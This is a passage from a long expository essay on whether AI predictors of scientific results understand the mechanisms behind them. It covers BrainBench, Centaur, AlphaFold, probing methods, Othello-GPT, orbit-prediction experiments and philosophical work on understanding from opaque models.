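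The models were more accurate on the questions that the experts considered predictable, so they had more of the information needed for those questions. But the models' own ratings did not identify which questions these were.

The models also had trouble using facts they could recall. Giving them background facts chosen by experts raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average. For most models, part of this gain came from facts they had already shown they could recall, since accuracy was lower when the researchers left those facts out. When the models wrote their own background notes, accuracy usually fell. These differences are small, but they suggest that the models could recall a fact without recognizing that it was relevant to the question.

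On BrainBench, by contrast, the models' perplexity gaps did track their accuracy. The two findings may be compatible, because a model's probabilities could track its accuracy even if its self-ratings do not. Sehwag and colleagues used self-ratings in SciPredict partly because the probabilities of many commercial models aren't available.

The calibration on BrainBench is not strong evidence of understanding either. A model that had learned only which results are common would still tend to show both a large gap and a correct answer when a result was of a familiar kind.

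Newer agents were still poor judges of their own work, even with hours to check it. In Science Prediction Universe, agents stated an expected score in 63 reports. The median expected score was 0.61, while the median actual score was 0.49. The expected scores had almost no relation to the actual scores, with a correlation of 0.13. Tu and colleagues found that in these reports the agents usually tested how much their ranking changed when they weighted the parts of the calculation differently, but not whether they were calculating the right quantity. For example, an agent that ranked molecules by emission strength when that was the wrong quantity could keep varying the weights and become more confident in a wrong answer.

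### Changing the instructions in psychology experiments

Changing part of a case tests more directly what a predictor relies on. Critics have tried this with Centaur, a model of human choices introduced in 2025. Binz and colleagues built it by further training Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on more than ten million decisions that people had made in psychology experiments. *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a paper critical of the model, reports that it predicts people's responses better than existing cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments. These cognitive models are sets of equations that psychologists write for particular tasks, describing for instance how much a reward changes the next choice.

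Researchers often score such predictions by the logarithm of perplexity, calculated over people's choices instead of words. Giving each of two options a 50% chance scores 0.69. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), another critique, reports a score of 0.51 for Centaur on the two-step task, in which people repeatedly choose between options whose chances of reward drift over time. Centaur's own choices in this task vary in much the same way as people's, from planning ahead to repeating whatever brought a reward.

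A score like that does not require any knowledge of the task. Suppose that people repeat their previous choice 80% of the time, for whatever reason. A predictor that knows only this would score

$$-(0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 0.50.$$

The 80% is invented, but it shows how much a simple habit could contribute.

Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking* describes how two researchers, Ding and Liu, tested whether Centaur uses information about the task by altering the text of four experiments. They removed the instructions in one version, removed everything except the participants' choices in another, and replaced the instructions with misleading ones in a third. Centaur still generally predicted the choices better than the cognitive models did, although it did best with the original text.

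*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reaches a similar conclusion from a separate analysis. It attributes much of Centaur's advantage to the way people's choices depend on their earlier ones. Centaur beat the cognitive models even when it had no information about the task. In other tasks, it did worse than those models once the researchers removed the history of earlier choices.

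These results show that Centaur can achieve much of its accuracy without the instructions, but this is a weaker objection to the model than it first seems. Habits are part of how people choose, so a model of human choice should include them. A long list of choices also contains information about the task, since people who keep switching are probably in a different situation from people who never switch.

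The result with misleading instructions is even harder to interpret. The participants had chosen under the real instructions, so a predictor that relied on the false ones should have done badly. But a psychologist would also disregard the false instructions after seeing dozens of choices that plainly do not follow them.

Centaur's defenders can also point to Binz and colleagues' report that it predicted choices in scenarios it had not encountered in training. Live Science notes that Ding and Liu did not address this result. The strength of this evidence depends on what was new in the scenarios. Changing only the story around a choice tests whether Centaur's predictions stay accurate despite irrelevant wording, whereas changing the rule for earning rewards tests whether it can predict what people will do when the task itself changes. Burr, quoted in Live Science, thinks the broader programme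 survives but that the critics have shifted the burden of proof.

A better test would change the instructions for the participants as well as for Centaur. Researchers could tell one group that their points are worth money and another that the points are worth nothing, and check whether Centaur predicts the difference between the groups. The first few choices would be the most informative, because Centaur would have almost no earlier choices to rely on. The theorems that connect robust success with causal models concern changes like this, which also change the right prediction.

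Jeffrey Bowers, a professor at Bristol, and colleagues tested Centaur on other abilities and found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. This counts more against the idea that Centaur makes choices the way people do than against its predictions of those choices. Psychologists might still be able to use such a model to improve their theories, even if it works quite differently from a mind.

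### Changing a protein so that a molecule no longer fits

Chemistry allows a cleaner test because chemists can often predict the effect of a change. Some AI systems, including AlphaFold 3, predict the structure that forms when a small molecule, such as a drug, binds to a protein. The molecule usually sits in a pocket, where particular amino acids hold it in place through their shape and electric charge. If a system has learned this mechanism, its predictions should change when those amino acids change.

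In 2025 Matthew Masters and colleagues tested several of these systems by altering the pocket. In one test they replaced the amino acids that line it with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of what holds the molecule. In another they used phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the space. Either change should prevent the molecule from binding as before, but the systems often still placed it in or near the original pocket, sometimes with its atoms overlapping the protein's.

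A system that relied on resemblance to known structures would behave this way. Changing a dozen amino acids in a protein of several hundred leaves most of the sequence intact, so the altered protein still resembles one that binds the molecule. The correct predictions for the unaltered protein could also have come from this resemblance, and testing only on natural proteins would not show whether they did.

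The format of the task explains part of the failure. The systems always produce a structure that includes the molecule, so they cannot directly indicate that it does not bind. But they could have placed it somewhere else or reported low confidence. A stricter test would involve making the altered proteins in a laboratory and measuring whether the molecule binds, because chemists' expectations can be wrong, especially about smaller changes.

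The systems learn mostly from structures that scientists have determined by experiment, and a structure of a protein with a drug in its pocket exists only if the drug bound there. A system can therefore match nearly all of these examples without learning what prevents a drug from binding. Training on failed attempts might help, but scientists publish far fewer of those.

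## What do probes of a model's internals show?

Researchers who have a copy of a model can look for the mechanism more directly by checking whether its activations, the numbers it calculates on the way to an answer, represent the factors that the experimental result depends on.

### How a probe works and how it can mislead

The usual tool is a probe, a small model that tries to work out some quantity from another model's activations. Suppose that a language model processes 1,000 descriptions of experiments on mice, and that the amygdala cells are silent during the lesson in half of them. For each description, a researcher records the activations $h$, a list of perhaps 4,000 numbers, and fits a weighted sum

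$$\hat z = w \cdot h + b$$

to predict whether the cells were silent ($z=1$) or active ($z=0$). The researcher adjusts only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and leaves the language model as it is. If the probe is right about new descriptions, the activations contain the information in some form.

But much of a probe's accuracy may come from what the probe itself learned in training. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) argues that a probe's results depend on more than the activations it is given. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that a probe can identify "walk" as a verb by memorising the word, even if the activations contain nothing about grammar.

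A control task measures how much a probe can learn in this way. Researchers give every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "walk" might always count as an adjective, and train the same probe on those labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If selectivity is low, researchers can't tell whether the probe found anything the model learned.

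Control tasks, which test a method on random labels, can mislead too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that scored about 94% on parts of speech and 74% on random labels. These scores made it look like the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other results suggested the opposite. The random-label score was probably high because activations also contain information about which word the model is processing, which helps in predicting those labels.

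Another check is to probe an untrained model. In *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, Bao (2026) studied DreamerV3, a system that learns to predict video, using videos of a swinging pendulum. Bao searched its activations for a quantity that stays constant during each swing, as energy does. The quantity's correlation with the pendulum's energy was about 0.97 in three trained models and ranged from 0.17 to 0.91 in six untrained models with random parameters. A random network can transform its input without losing the information in it, so a search can sometimes recover the energy from a network that has learned nothing.

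Even when the information comes from training, the model may not use it. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict what happens when a simulated robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. In one model, a linear probe recovered drag only weakly, but the model's forecasts of how far objects would glide changed with drag at almost exactly the right rate. In another, a probe recovered drag almost perfectly, but the model forecast that objects with more drag would glide further. Judged by the probes alone, the second model would wrongly appear to understand drag better.

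The prediction task also seems to affect what a model encodes. Tan and colleagues could not recover an object's stiffness from a model that received touch readings only as input, but could partly recover it from one that had to predict those readings.

Researchers can test whether a model uses some information by changing its activations and seeing whether its output changes. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes one method, activation patching, in which researchers run the model on two inputs, copy some of the activations from one run into the other, and check how the prediction changes.

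When the trained models continued a video on their own, the energy-like quantity drifted. Bao also changed the activations to correct this drift at each step, which reduced errors by about 3% in all three models. Holding a random quantity constant instead usually made the errors much larger, although in one model a few of the random quantities reduced errors more than the energy-like one did.

### A model that keeps track of an Othello board

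Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), is the best-known case in which both a probe and an intervention succeeded. In Othello, players place discs on an 8-by-8 board to trap lines of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The team trained a small language model to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves. The lists did not describe the board, the colours or the rules, and there are far too many possible games to memorise.

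*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that more than 99% of the moves the model predicts are legal. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that a weighted sum of the model's activations is enough to recover the contents of the board. The result depended on whether the probe looked for black and white discs or for the current player's and the opponent's discs, so a failed probe may mean only that researchers looked for the right information in the wrong form.

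Researchers then edited the encoded board to test whether the model used it. Suppose a row contains a black disc, a white disc and an empty square, in that order. Black may play on the empty square because this traps the white disc. If researchers edit the activations to encode the white disc as black, a model that uses the encoding should stop predicting that move, unless another line makes it legal. Edits to the encoded board did change the model's predicted moves, so the model was using the encoding.

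In 2024, a post on the forum LessWrong objected that Othello-GPT had learned "a bag of heuristics", meaning many local rules instead of one general procedure. A local rule might be that if a player has just taken a certain corner and already holds the third square along that edge, any disc between them now belongs to that player. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* also looks for parts of the network that follow simple rules.

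The objection is about how the model works out the board, and the edits show that the model then uses that board. Many correct local rules can also together form a good model of a game whose rules are local. Such a set of rules would differ from a general procedure in unusual positions that none of the rules cover, where the general procedure would still give the right board. The low error rate implies that such positions are rare in ordinary games, but a tester could search for them.

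### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested models on new tasks instead of looking inside them. Their main example was whether a model trained only to predict orbits would learn Newton's law of gravitation. Kepler could predict where planets would be by fitting ellipses to their orbits. Newton's law explained the ellipses and also applied to problems unrelated to orbits.

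The team simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. They trained a transformer, the design behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were very accurate, with an average squared error one step ahead roughly 6,000 times smaller than the error from predicting that the planet would stay where it was.

The team's test, which they call an inductive bias probe, examines what a model concludes from a small amount of new data. It is easiest to follow in one of their simpler examples, which MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* explains with a frog on a row of lily pads. The frog announces each move as "right", "left" or "stay", and a model learns to predict the next announcement. To check whether the model keeps track of which pad the frog is on, the researchers take these steps:

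1. Give each pad a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Take 100 sequences of moves, and give each one the label of the pad where the frog ends up.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on these examples, meaning train it further so that it outputs the label.
4. Have the copy label new sequences.
5. Repeat with new random labels until there are 100 copies, and compare their answers.

If the frog starts on the first pad, "right, right, left" and "stay, right" both take it to the second. If the original model keeps track of the pad, each copy should give these two sequences the same label. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two sequences, and let $\hat m_D(x)$ be the label that the copy trained on dataset $D$ gives to $x$. The two scores are

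$$\text{respecting state} = P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \text{same pad}\big),$$

$$\text{distinguishing state} = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \text{different pads}\big).$$

Both measures are necessary, because a model that gave every sequence the same label would score perfectly on the first. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. With five pads, the transformer always predicted legal moves, but it scored only 0.48 on the first measure and 0.68 on the second.

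An orbit's state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers fine-tuned 100 copies of the model, each on a different function of the state, and compared them with a simple model that received the true state as input. The copies often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states, and different outputs for orbits in nearly the same state.

The team also fine-tuned the transformer to output the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

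$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The predicted forces were poor. To find out what law they followed, the researchers used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers. On five samples of solar systems it returned five different formulas, including

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1)) \quad\text{and}\quad F \propto \sin\!\Big(r + 8569.2 + \frac{1}{m_1}\Big).$$

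The first implies that the force does not depend on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time when the team applied it to a model that received the true state.

Vafa and colleagues' results show that the transformer had not learned Newton's law, but they are weak evidence for the conclusion that it behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. All five formulas describe the same fine-tuned model, and symbolic regression always returns some formula. If no short formula fits the model's predictions, the search would probably find a different bad one for each sample.

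The model could also do well on its training task without learning about forces. The simulated planets did not pull on each other, so each followed an ellipse, and a model that had worked out the ellipse could predict the rest of the orbit. Nobody intervened during the simulations, for example by making the star heavier halfway through. The theorems that connect success with causal models apply to predictors that can handle such changes, so they give no reason to expect this model to have learned Newton's law.

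The same paper found that Othello models often recover only enough of the board to work out the legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the right one.

Training on moves still helped the models with another task. A transformer first trained to predict moves was 96% accurate at identifying which player had more discs, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch. But the same training did not improve the transformer's scores on the test with random labels. These results are hard to reconcile, and they suggest that a model can score low on the random-label test and still have learned something useful about the state.

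The researchers also tested three general-purpose language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's path and the force at 10 of its 450 points, then asked for the remaining values without mentioning that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor. Newton's law presumably appeared many times in the training data, so the models seem to have had trouble recognising that it applied.

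### Experiments that recover some of Newton

Fine-tuning may have damaged what it was supposed to measure. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained model unchanged and fitted a linear probe to its activations. Across 50 test sets outside the training range, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. A probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the model's processing had made the force much easier for a probe to recover.

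They trace the damage to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. Fine-tuning on such narrow data weakened the model's encoding of speed and distance, which it would have needed to calculate forces elsewhere.

The objection is good, but it doesn't show that the model learned Newton's law. The formula that Internò and colleagues extracted from their probe contains a $1/r^2$ term, but adds it to a leftover expression instead of multiplying it by the masses. They also did not edit the activations to test whether the model uses the force to predict positions. And Vafa and colleagues were asking how the model handles new tasks. If ordinary fine-tuning erases its knowledge of forces, that knowledge won't help much on the tasks it is fine-tuned for.

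In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) changed the original training. They point out that Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the model had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other, and learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise to the inputs so that small errors would not build up.

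Liu and colleagues then varied how many past positions the model received. With 100 positions, a linear probe recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the probe recovered the force ($R^2$ of 0.999) better than the dimensions of the ellipse. They call the model given 100 positions Keplerian and the one given two Newtonian.

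The second result is less surprising than it seems. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, a planet with acceleration $a_t$ moves from position $x_t$ to approximately

$$x_{t+1} \approx 2x_t - x_{t-1} + a_t\,\Delta t^2 .$$

Rearranging this gives the acceleration in terms of the model's two inputs and its output. For a planet of fixed mass, acceleration is proportional to force, so a model that receives two positions and accurately predicts the third must contain the force in some form. Liu and colleagues also gave every star the same mass, so their experiment could not show whether the model had learned how a heavier star would change the orbit. They speculate that a Newtonian model would work better in radically new situations.

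The Keplerian model made more accurate long-range forecasts because fitting a whole ellipse averages out noise in individual positions. As in Shmueli's case, the model closer to the true mechanism predicted less well.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the bins but changed the training. One version of the model predicted a planet's movement relative to its star and also learned how the model's own activations should change from one moment to the next. After fine-tuning on 25 known forces per orbit, this version predicted the force's direction better than the plain version, scoring 0.54 against 0.34, where 1 is perfect. Its score fell to 0.41 when the researchers doubled the star's mass without further training. The model's force predictions still fall far short of Newton's law, and these figures come from a single training run.

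Christou and colleagues also found that more accurate forecasts don't always follow physical laws more closely. Giving a model information about the distances and relative motion between bodies cut its position error from 0.203 to 0.063. But its forecasts conserved angular momentum less well, though angular momentum stays constant in a real orbit of this kind.

*JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes a model that recovered Kepler's third law through a different training method. It learned from simulated positions and velocities, without physical labels. Its internal frequencies scaled as orbit size to the power −1.4991, close to the law's −1.5. However, the researchers knew which relation to look for, and the law describes how long orbits take but does not involve force.

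### Physics inside other science models

Probes have also found physical quantities in models of more complicated systems. Internò and colleagues studied networks that predict how simulated gases change over time. For one turbulent gas, they extracted a formula in which the internal energy is 1.48 times the pressure, close to the true figure of 1.5. For an exploding star, where the networks predicted badly, the linear probe found almost nothing. Full fine-tuning still raised the correlation with the true energy to 0.71. So fine-tuning, which can erase physics a model has learned, can also make a model seem to have learned physics when it hasn't.

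AlphaFold is a more disputed case. Most proteins settle into the shape with the lowest free energy, so a function that calculated this energy for any shape could tell good predictions from bad ones. James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov argued in 2022 that AlphaFold had learned an accurate function of this kind. *Protein Language Models and Structure Prediction* (2022) summarises their account, in which AlphaFold uses evolutionary data to find a low-energy shape. These data help because parts of a protein that tend to change together across species probably touch.

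If this is right, AlphaFold has something like a mechanism as well as a memory for known shapes. It would use evolutionary information to work out roughly where to look for a protein's shape, and physics to help judge the shapes it finds.

The same year, Carlos Outeiral and colleagues published "Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding". The two views may be compatible, because energy is a property of each shape a protein takes as it folds. A model could therefore rank two shapes by energy without being able to predict how the protein would reach the lower-energy one.

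Proteins that switch between two shapes are harder for the energy account to explain. An accurate energy function should give both shapes a low energy, but another 2022 paper reported that AlphaFold2 fails to predict the switching. *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* (2024) also treats these proteins as a weakness. The energy function might be accurate only for shapes close to those in the training data, or the evolutionary data might always lead the search to the same low-energy shape. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by giving AlphaFold both known shapes and checking whether it rates each of them highly.

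Researchers have also started to examine the computation itself. *Match and Correct* (2026), for example, describes a pattern of computation that recurs across the layers of AlphaFold's central component. If AlphaFold calculates something like an energy, this kind of work could eventually show which part does so, and editing that part should then change which shapes AlphaFold predicts.

### From mechanisms to understanding

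None of these findings counts as understanding until someone specifies which mechanisms matter. Beckmann and Queloz propose three grades:

- **Conceptual understanding** requires an internal feature that connects the different forms in which something appears. For example, the same feature might respond to "amygdala", to its name in other languages and to a description of where it is.
- **Understanding the state of the world** requires connecting such features into facts and updating them as things change, as Othello-GPT does with its board.
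- **Principled understanding** requires a compact mechanism that ties many facts together, so that the model no longer has to store each one.

These grades are useful because a model can reach one without reaching the next. Othello-GPT tracks the board, but it may do so with a collection of local rules, so it could reach the second grade without reaching the third.

The first grade may be too easy to reach. Bao found energy in networks that had learned nothing, so a feature should count only if it results from training and the model uses it. A network could well reach the third grade with a mechanism that applies one compact rule, "expect what similar studies found," to thousands of results. That mechanism would connect the facts through patterns in the literature instead of the workings of the brain. The third grade should therefore also require that the mechanism correspond to what produces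 the results.

Researchers also disagree about how deep the principle has to be. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) compares two systems that predict where Mars will appear in the sky, one of which first calculates the positions of Earth and Mars in space. It credits Kepler with a greater understanding of the orbits because his compact geometric model could reproduce the astronomical tables. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, hold that their Keplerian model fits curves without capturing the real mechanism.

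By the working definition, the answer depends on the question being asked. Kepler's laws are enough to calculate how long a planet would take to go round the same star in a wider orbit, but they don't cover a change in the star's mass. If the star were twice as heavy, Newton's law implies that a planet would take about 71% as long to complete an orbit of the same size, because the period is proportional to $1/\sqrt{M}$, where $M$ is the star's mass. A model that had learned only Kepler's laws for the original star would predict no change in the period.

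### What a study of outcome prediction would have to measure

No published study appears to probe a language model while it predicts the results of experiments. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) offers a template from a simpler task, predicting sequences that depend on a hidden, changing state. The researchers list several algorithms that could produce the predictions and work out which quantities each would have to track. They then test which of these quantities best explains the model's predictions and drives them.

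For the mouse experiment, the candidates would be the usual result of similar studies, the result the authors hope for, and whether the cells were active during the lesson. All three normally imply "less freezing", so the researchers would have to write descriptions in which the candidates imply different results.

| Description | Usual result | Result the authors hope for | Result given the cells' activity |
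|---|---|---|---|
| Standard experiment | Less | Less | Less |
| The mice lack the drug's receptor, which the authors mention only in passing | Less | Less | No change |
| The authors expect silencing to increase fear | Less | More | Less |

The researchers could then train a probe for each candidate, with control tasks and an untrained model for comparison. Whatever the probes found, patching would have to show which candidate the model uses. Suppose that the model gives "less" a probability of 0.75 for the standard experiment and 0.20 for mice without the receptor. The researchers copy the activations that seem to encode the cells' activity from the second run into the first, and the probability falls to 0.31. The share of the difference that the patch carries over is

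$$\frac{0.75-0.31}{0.75-0.20} = 0.80 .$$

Even then, the patch might work only because it carries the phrase "lack the receptor", which the model associates with failed experiments. So the researchers should also copy activations from a description in which the cells are active for another reason, such as the drug wearing off before the lesson. If both patches have the same effect, the model probably represents the cells' activity and not just the wording. The patches should also change the model's predictions about electrical recordings from the cells, but not its predictions about the animals' weight.

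The work requires access to a model's activations, which outside researchers don't have for most of the strongest commercial systems. It also requires experiments whose mechanism is well established, since nobody can build a probe for a cause that scientists haven't identified. The models in the main BrainBench comparison have public weights, so researchers could start with those and with well-studied circuits such as the one for fear.

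## Can scientists gain understanding from a predictor they cannot read?

Even scientists who can't examine a predictor's activations might come to understand a phenomenon better by using its predictions.

### Is opacity the obstacle?

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan (2022) argues that a model can explain a lot even if nobody can read it. Sullivan thinks the main obstacle to understanding is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

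Even a simple model can have this problem. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, two kinds of coins on a checkerboard stand for people of two races. A coin stays where it is if at least 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind, and otherwise moves to the nearest empty square. The board still ends up segregated.

Every part of Schelling's segregation model is visible, but at first the model showed only how segregation *could* arise. Institutional racism might have been the cause in every real city. The model could help explain actual cities only after researchers found limited evidence that preferences about neighbors' race affect where people live. Studying the movements of individual coins in the model would not have provided that evidence.

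Sullivan compares three neural networks that are equally hard to read. One identifies melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs of moles. Doctors already have extensive evidence relating a mole's appearance to cancer, so the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) applies the idea of link uncertainty to astronomy. It similarly argues that the understanding gained from machine learning is grounded in existing models that scientists can read.

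The second network, Deep Patient, uses medical records to predict 78 conditions, including schizophrenia. It had trouble predicting uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. Its developers suspected this was because doctors often screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test is a poor predictor of who will develop the disease. Sullivan infers that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests.

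The third network predicts from dating-site photographs whether someone is gay. With five photographs of each person, it scored 91% at telling gay men from straight men. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation and facial features. But the network also used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones, so its accurate predictions explain nothing about the origins of sexual orientation.

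Other philosophers have replied that this comparison supports only half of Sullivan's argument. If equally opaque models provide different amounts of understanding, the evidence for the link must matter, but opacity could matter too. They also argue that opacity and the evidence for the link are hard to separate, because studying how a model works is one way to find out whether it relies on the right features. In the pneumonia project, researchers found the asthma problem by reading the rules a model had learned. A trial that sent asthmatic patients home would also have revealed the problem, but patients could have died.

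Sullivan compares an opaque network to a program that calculates factorials, which people can use without knowing how it works. The critics answer that we know what a factorial is, whereas nobody can write down the function that an image classifier calculates. There are about $10^{236}$ possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, but a standard test of reading handwritten digits uses only 10,000 images. Researchers also can't fully explain why networks that can memorise randomly labelled images still learn general patterns when the labels are correct. Without that explanation, it is hard to know which inputs a network will fail on.

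The critics accept that opaque models can suggest hypotheses and reveal correlations. They consider this a kind of understanding, but not an understanding of why something happens.

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks that Sullivan has identified the wrong uncertainty. Unlike Schelling's checkerboard, a machine-learning model is built from data about the phenomenon, so it already has an empirical basis. Scientists are instead uncertain about the causal mechanism behind the dependencies the model has found, which Jensen calls "mechanism uncertainty". This describes BrainBench well, since the models' perplexities are clearly related to real results but the reason is still uncertain.

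### Asking about experiments nobody has run

Suppose tests had removed this doubt for the fear cells in the amygdala, and a predictor forecasts that animals will freeze less when experimenters silence these cells. The forecast alone doesn't explain why, but a neuroscientist can get forecasts for variations on the experiment.

Suppose the predictor forecasts a 40% drop in freezing if the lesson comes one hour after the drug, 38% after three hours, 10% after six hours and none after twelve. It also forecasts no drop if the mice receive the drug just after the lesson. These forecasts suggest that the cells have to be silent during the lesson for freezing to drop. The neuroscientist now has answers to several of Woodward's what-if questions without having read any of the predictor's parameters.

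The neuroscientist here uses the predictor as a cheap but fallible substitute for laboratory experiments, and works out from its predictions what the result depends on. If the predictions are wrong, the neuroscientist's account will be wrong too, even if it is coherent. Running the experiment at three and six hours would be a good check, because the predicted result changes most between those times.

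### Using a predictor to improve a theory

When scientists already have a theory, a predictor can help them find what the theory is missing. Peterson and colleagues used this approach on theories of risky choice in 2021. Psychologists have since done something similar with Centaur, the model of human choice whose critics found that it often predicts well without the instructions. An invented example shows the steps.

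Suppose psychologists ask people to choose between a sure amount of money and a gamble. They use thousands of problems, and 25 participants answer each one. Their theory is that people compare expected values, meaning each prize multiplied by its probability. They also train a neural network on some of the problems, then test the theory and the network on the rest.

They start by estimating how much of the variation anyone could predict. Let $y$ be the share of the $n$ participants who take the gamble, $s$ the share who would do so in the whole population, and $f$ the prediction. The expected squared error is

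$$E\big[(y-f)^2\big] = (s-f)^2 + \frac{s(1-s)}{n}.$$

The last term is noise from having only $n$ participants, and no theory can remove it. If people are fairly evenly divided on most problems, it is about $0.25/25 = 0.010$. If the theory's average error is 0.030 and the network's is 0.014, then 0.020 of the theory's error is avoidable, and the network avoids 0.016 of that, or 80%.

The comparison is encouraging because the network had not seen these problems before. Its success means that most of what the theory misses follows some general pattern rather than being specific to each problem.

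The psychologists then look for the problems on which the theory's predictions differ most from the network's. This works better than picking the problems where the theory's predictions were furthest from the data, because many of those misses are due to chance. If people are evenly divided on a problem, a sample of 25 will be off by at least 20 percentage points about 4% of the time. The network has learned from many similar problems, so its predictions are less affected by chance variation in any one sample.

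Suppose the network and the theory make different predictions on two kinds of problem. In one, people choose between $10 for certain and a 1% chance of $1,000. In the other, they choose between $950 for certain and a 95% chance of $1,000. The two options in each problem have the same expected value, so the theory predicts an even split. The network predicts that 70% will take the gamble in the first problem but only 25% will in the second.

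Now the psychologists need an idea, which the network doesn't supply. They might notice that people seem to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. Prospect theory, a well-known theory of risky choice, expresses this by replacing each probability $p$ with a weight:

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.61$, a 1% chance gets a weight of about 0.055 and a 95% chance a weight of about 0.79. The first gamble is worth about $55 to people instead of $10, and the second about $790 instead of $950, so the revised theory correctly predicts that people value the first gamble above its expected value and the second below. The revision adds one parameter, $\gamma$, and its effect is easy to see.

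Finally, the psychologists test the revised theory on new problems. If its error is 0.019, it has closed about 70% of the gap with the network, and they can repeat the process on the remaining disagreements. At some point, those disagreements may have no common pattern that a person could describe. A scientist would then have to choose between a readable theory and a slightly more accurate network.

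The procedure can also produce a wrong theory. Suppose the gambles with large prizes always appeared on the right of the screen, and people tended to choose whatever was on the right. The network would predict their choices accurately, and the psychologists would mistake a habit of clicking on the right for a feature of how people think about probability. Swapping the sides in a new experiment would reveal the mistake.

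This risk is greater for a language model that predicts neuroscience results. A neuroscientist who revised a theory of fear memory wherever its predictions differed from the model's might be fitting the theory to the habits of people who write abstracts. It would be safer to use those differences to choose experiments, and revise the theory only after seeing the results. Luo and colleagues similarly say that where a scientist's prediction differs from a model's, the difference may reveal a gap or an error in the literature, and running the study could lead to a breakthrough.

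### Believing that one understands

Scientists may also overestimate how much they have learned from a predictor. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett describe a possible future in which "we produce more but understand less", and name three illusions that could lead to it.

The illusion of explanatory depth is believing that one understands something more deeply than one does. A neuroscientist who has watched a model correctly predict dozens of results about fear memory might feel that the field understands fear memory, yet be unable to explain how cells store it.

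Under the illusion of exploratory breadth, scientists believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit their AI tools. For example, a laboratory that screens its ideas with a predictor of freezing scores may gradually stop asking about aspects of fear that nobody scores.

An AI tool's training data and developers give it a point of view. The illusion of objectivity is the belief that the tool has none, or that it represents every point of view. For example, scientists might treat a predictor's forecasts as a neutral check on their own hopes even though it was trained on journals that prefer positive findings.

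Messeri and Crockett do not oppose using AI in research. They argue from existing work on cognition and the social study of science, and do not measure how often scientists fall for these illusions. They also say that better AI would not remove the danger, and might increase it by making the tools easier to trust. That seems right about the illusion of explanatory depth, because users who often see a predictor fail are reminded that something is missing.

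Recent experiments have measured similar effects outside science. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026), 85 participants at European universities learned an academic concept and solved a logic puzzle with one of four AI assistants. Those with a standard chatbot rated their understanding highly but learned the least by objective measures. Those whose assistant gave guided hints learned the most, without a matching rise in frustration. An assistant that used "future-self explanations" brought people's ratings closest to what they had learned, though it took more effort to use.

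With only about 21 people per assistant, the differences between the groups are uncertain. The study also compared kinds of assistant with each other, so it doesn't show that people learn less with a chatbot than with a textbook.

AI-written explanations can make people feel that they understand more. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding such explanations to charts about an AI system's decisions raised users' perceived understanding by 0.47 standard deviations and their trust by 0.39. In the statistical analysis, perceived understanding accounted for nearly all of the increase in trust. The hypotheses concerned what users felt, so these results don't show whether the explanations taught them something or only read well.

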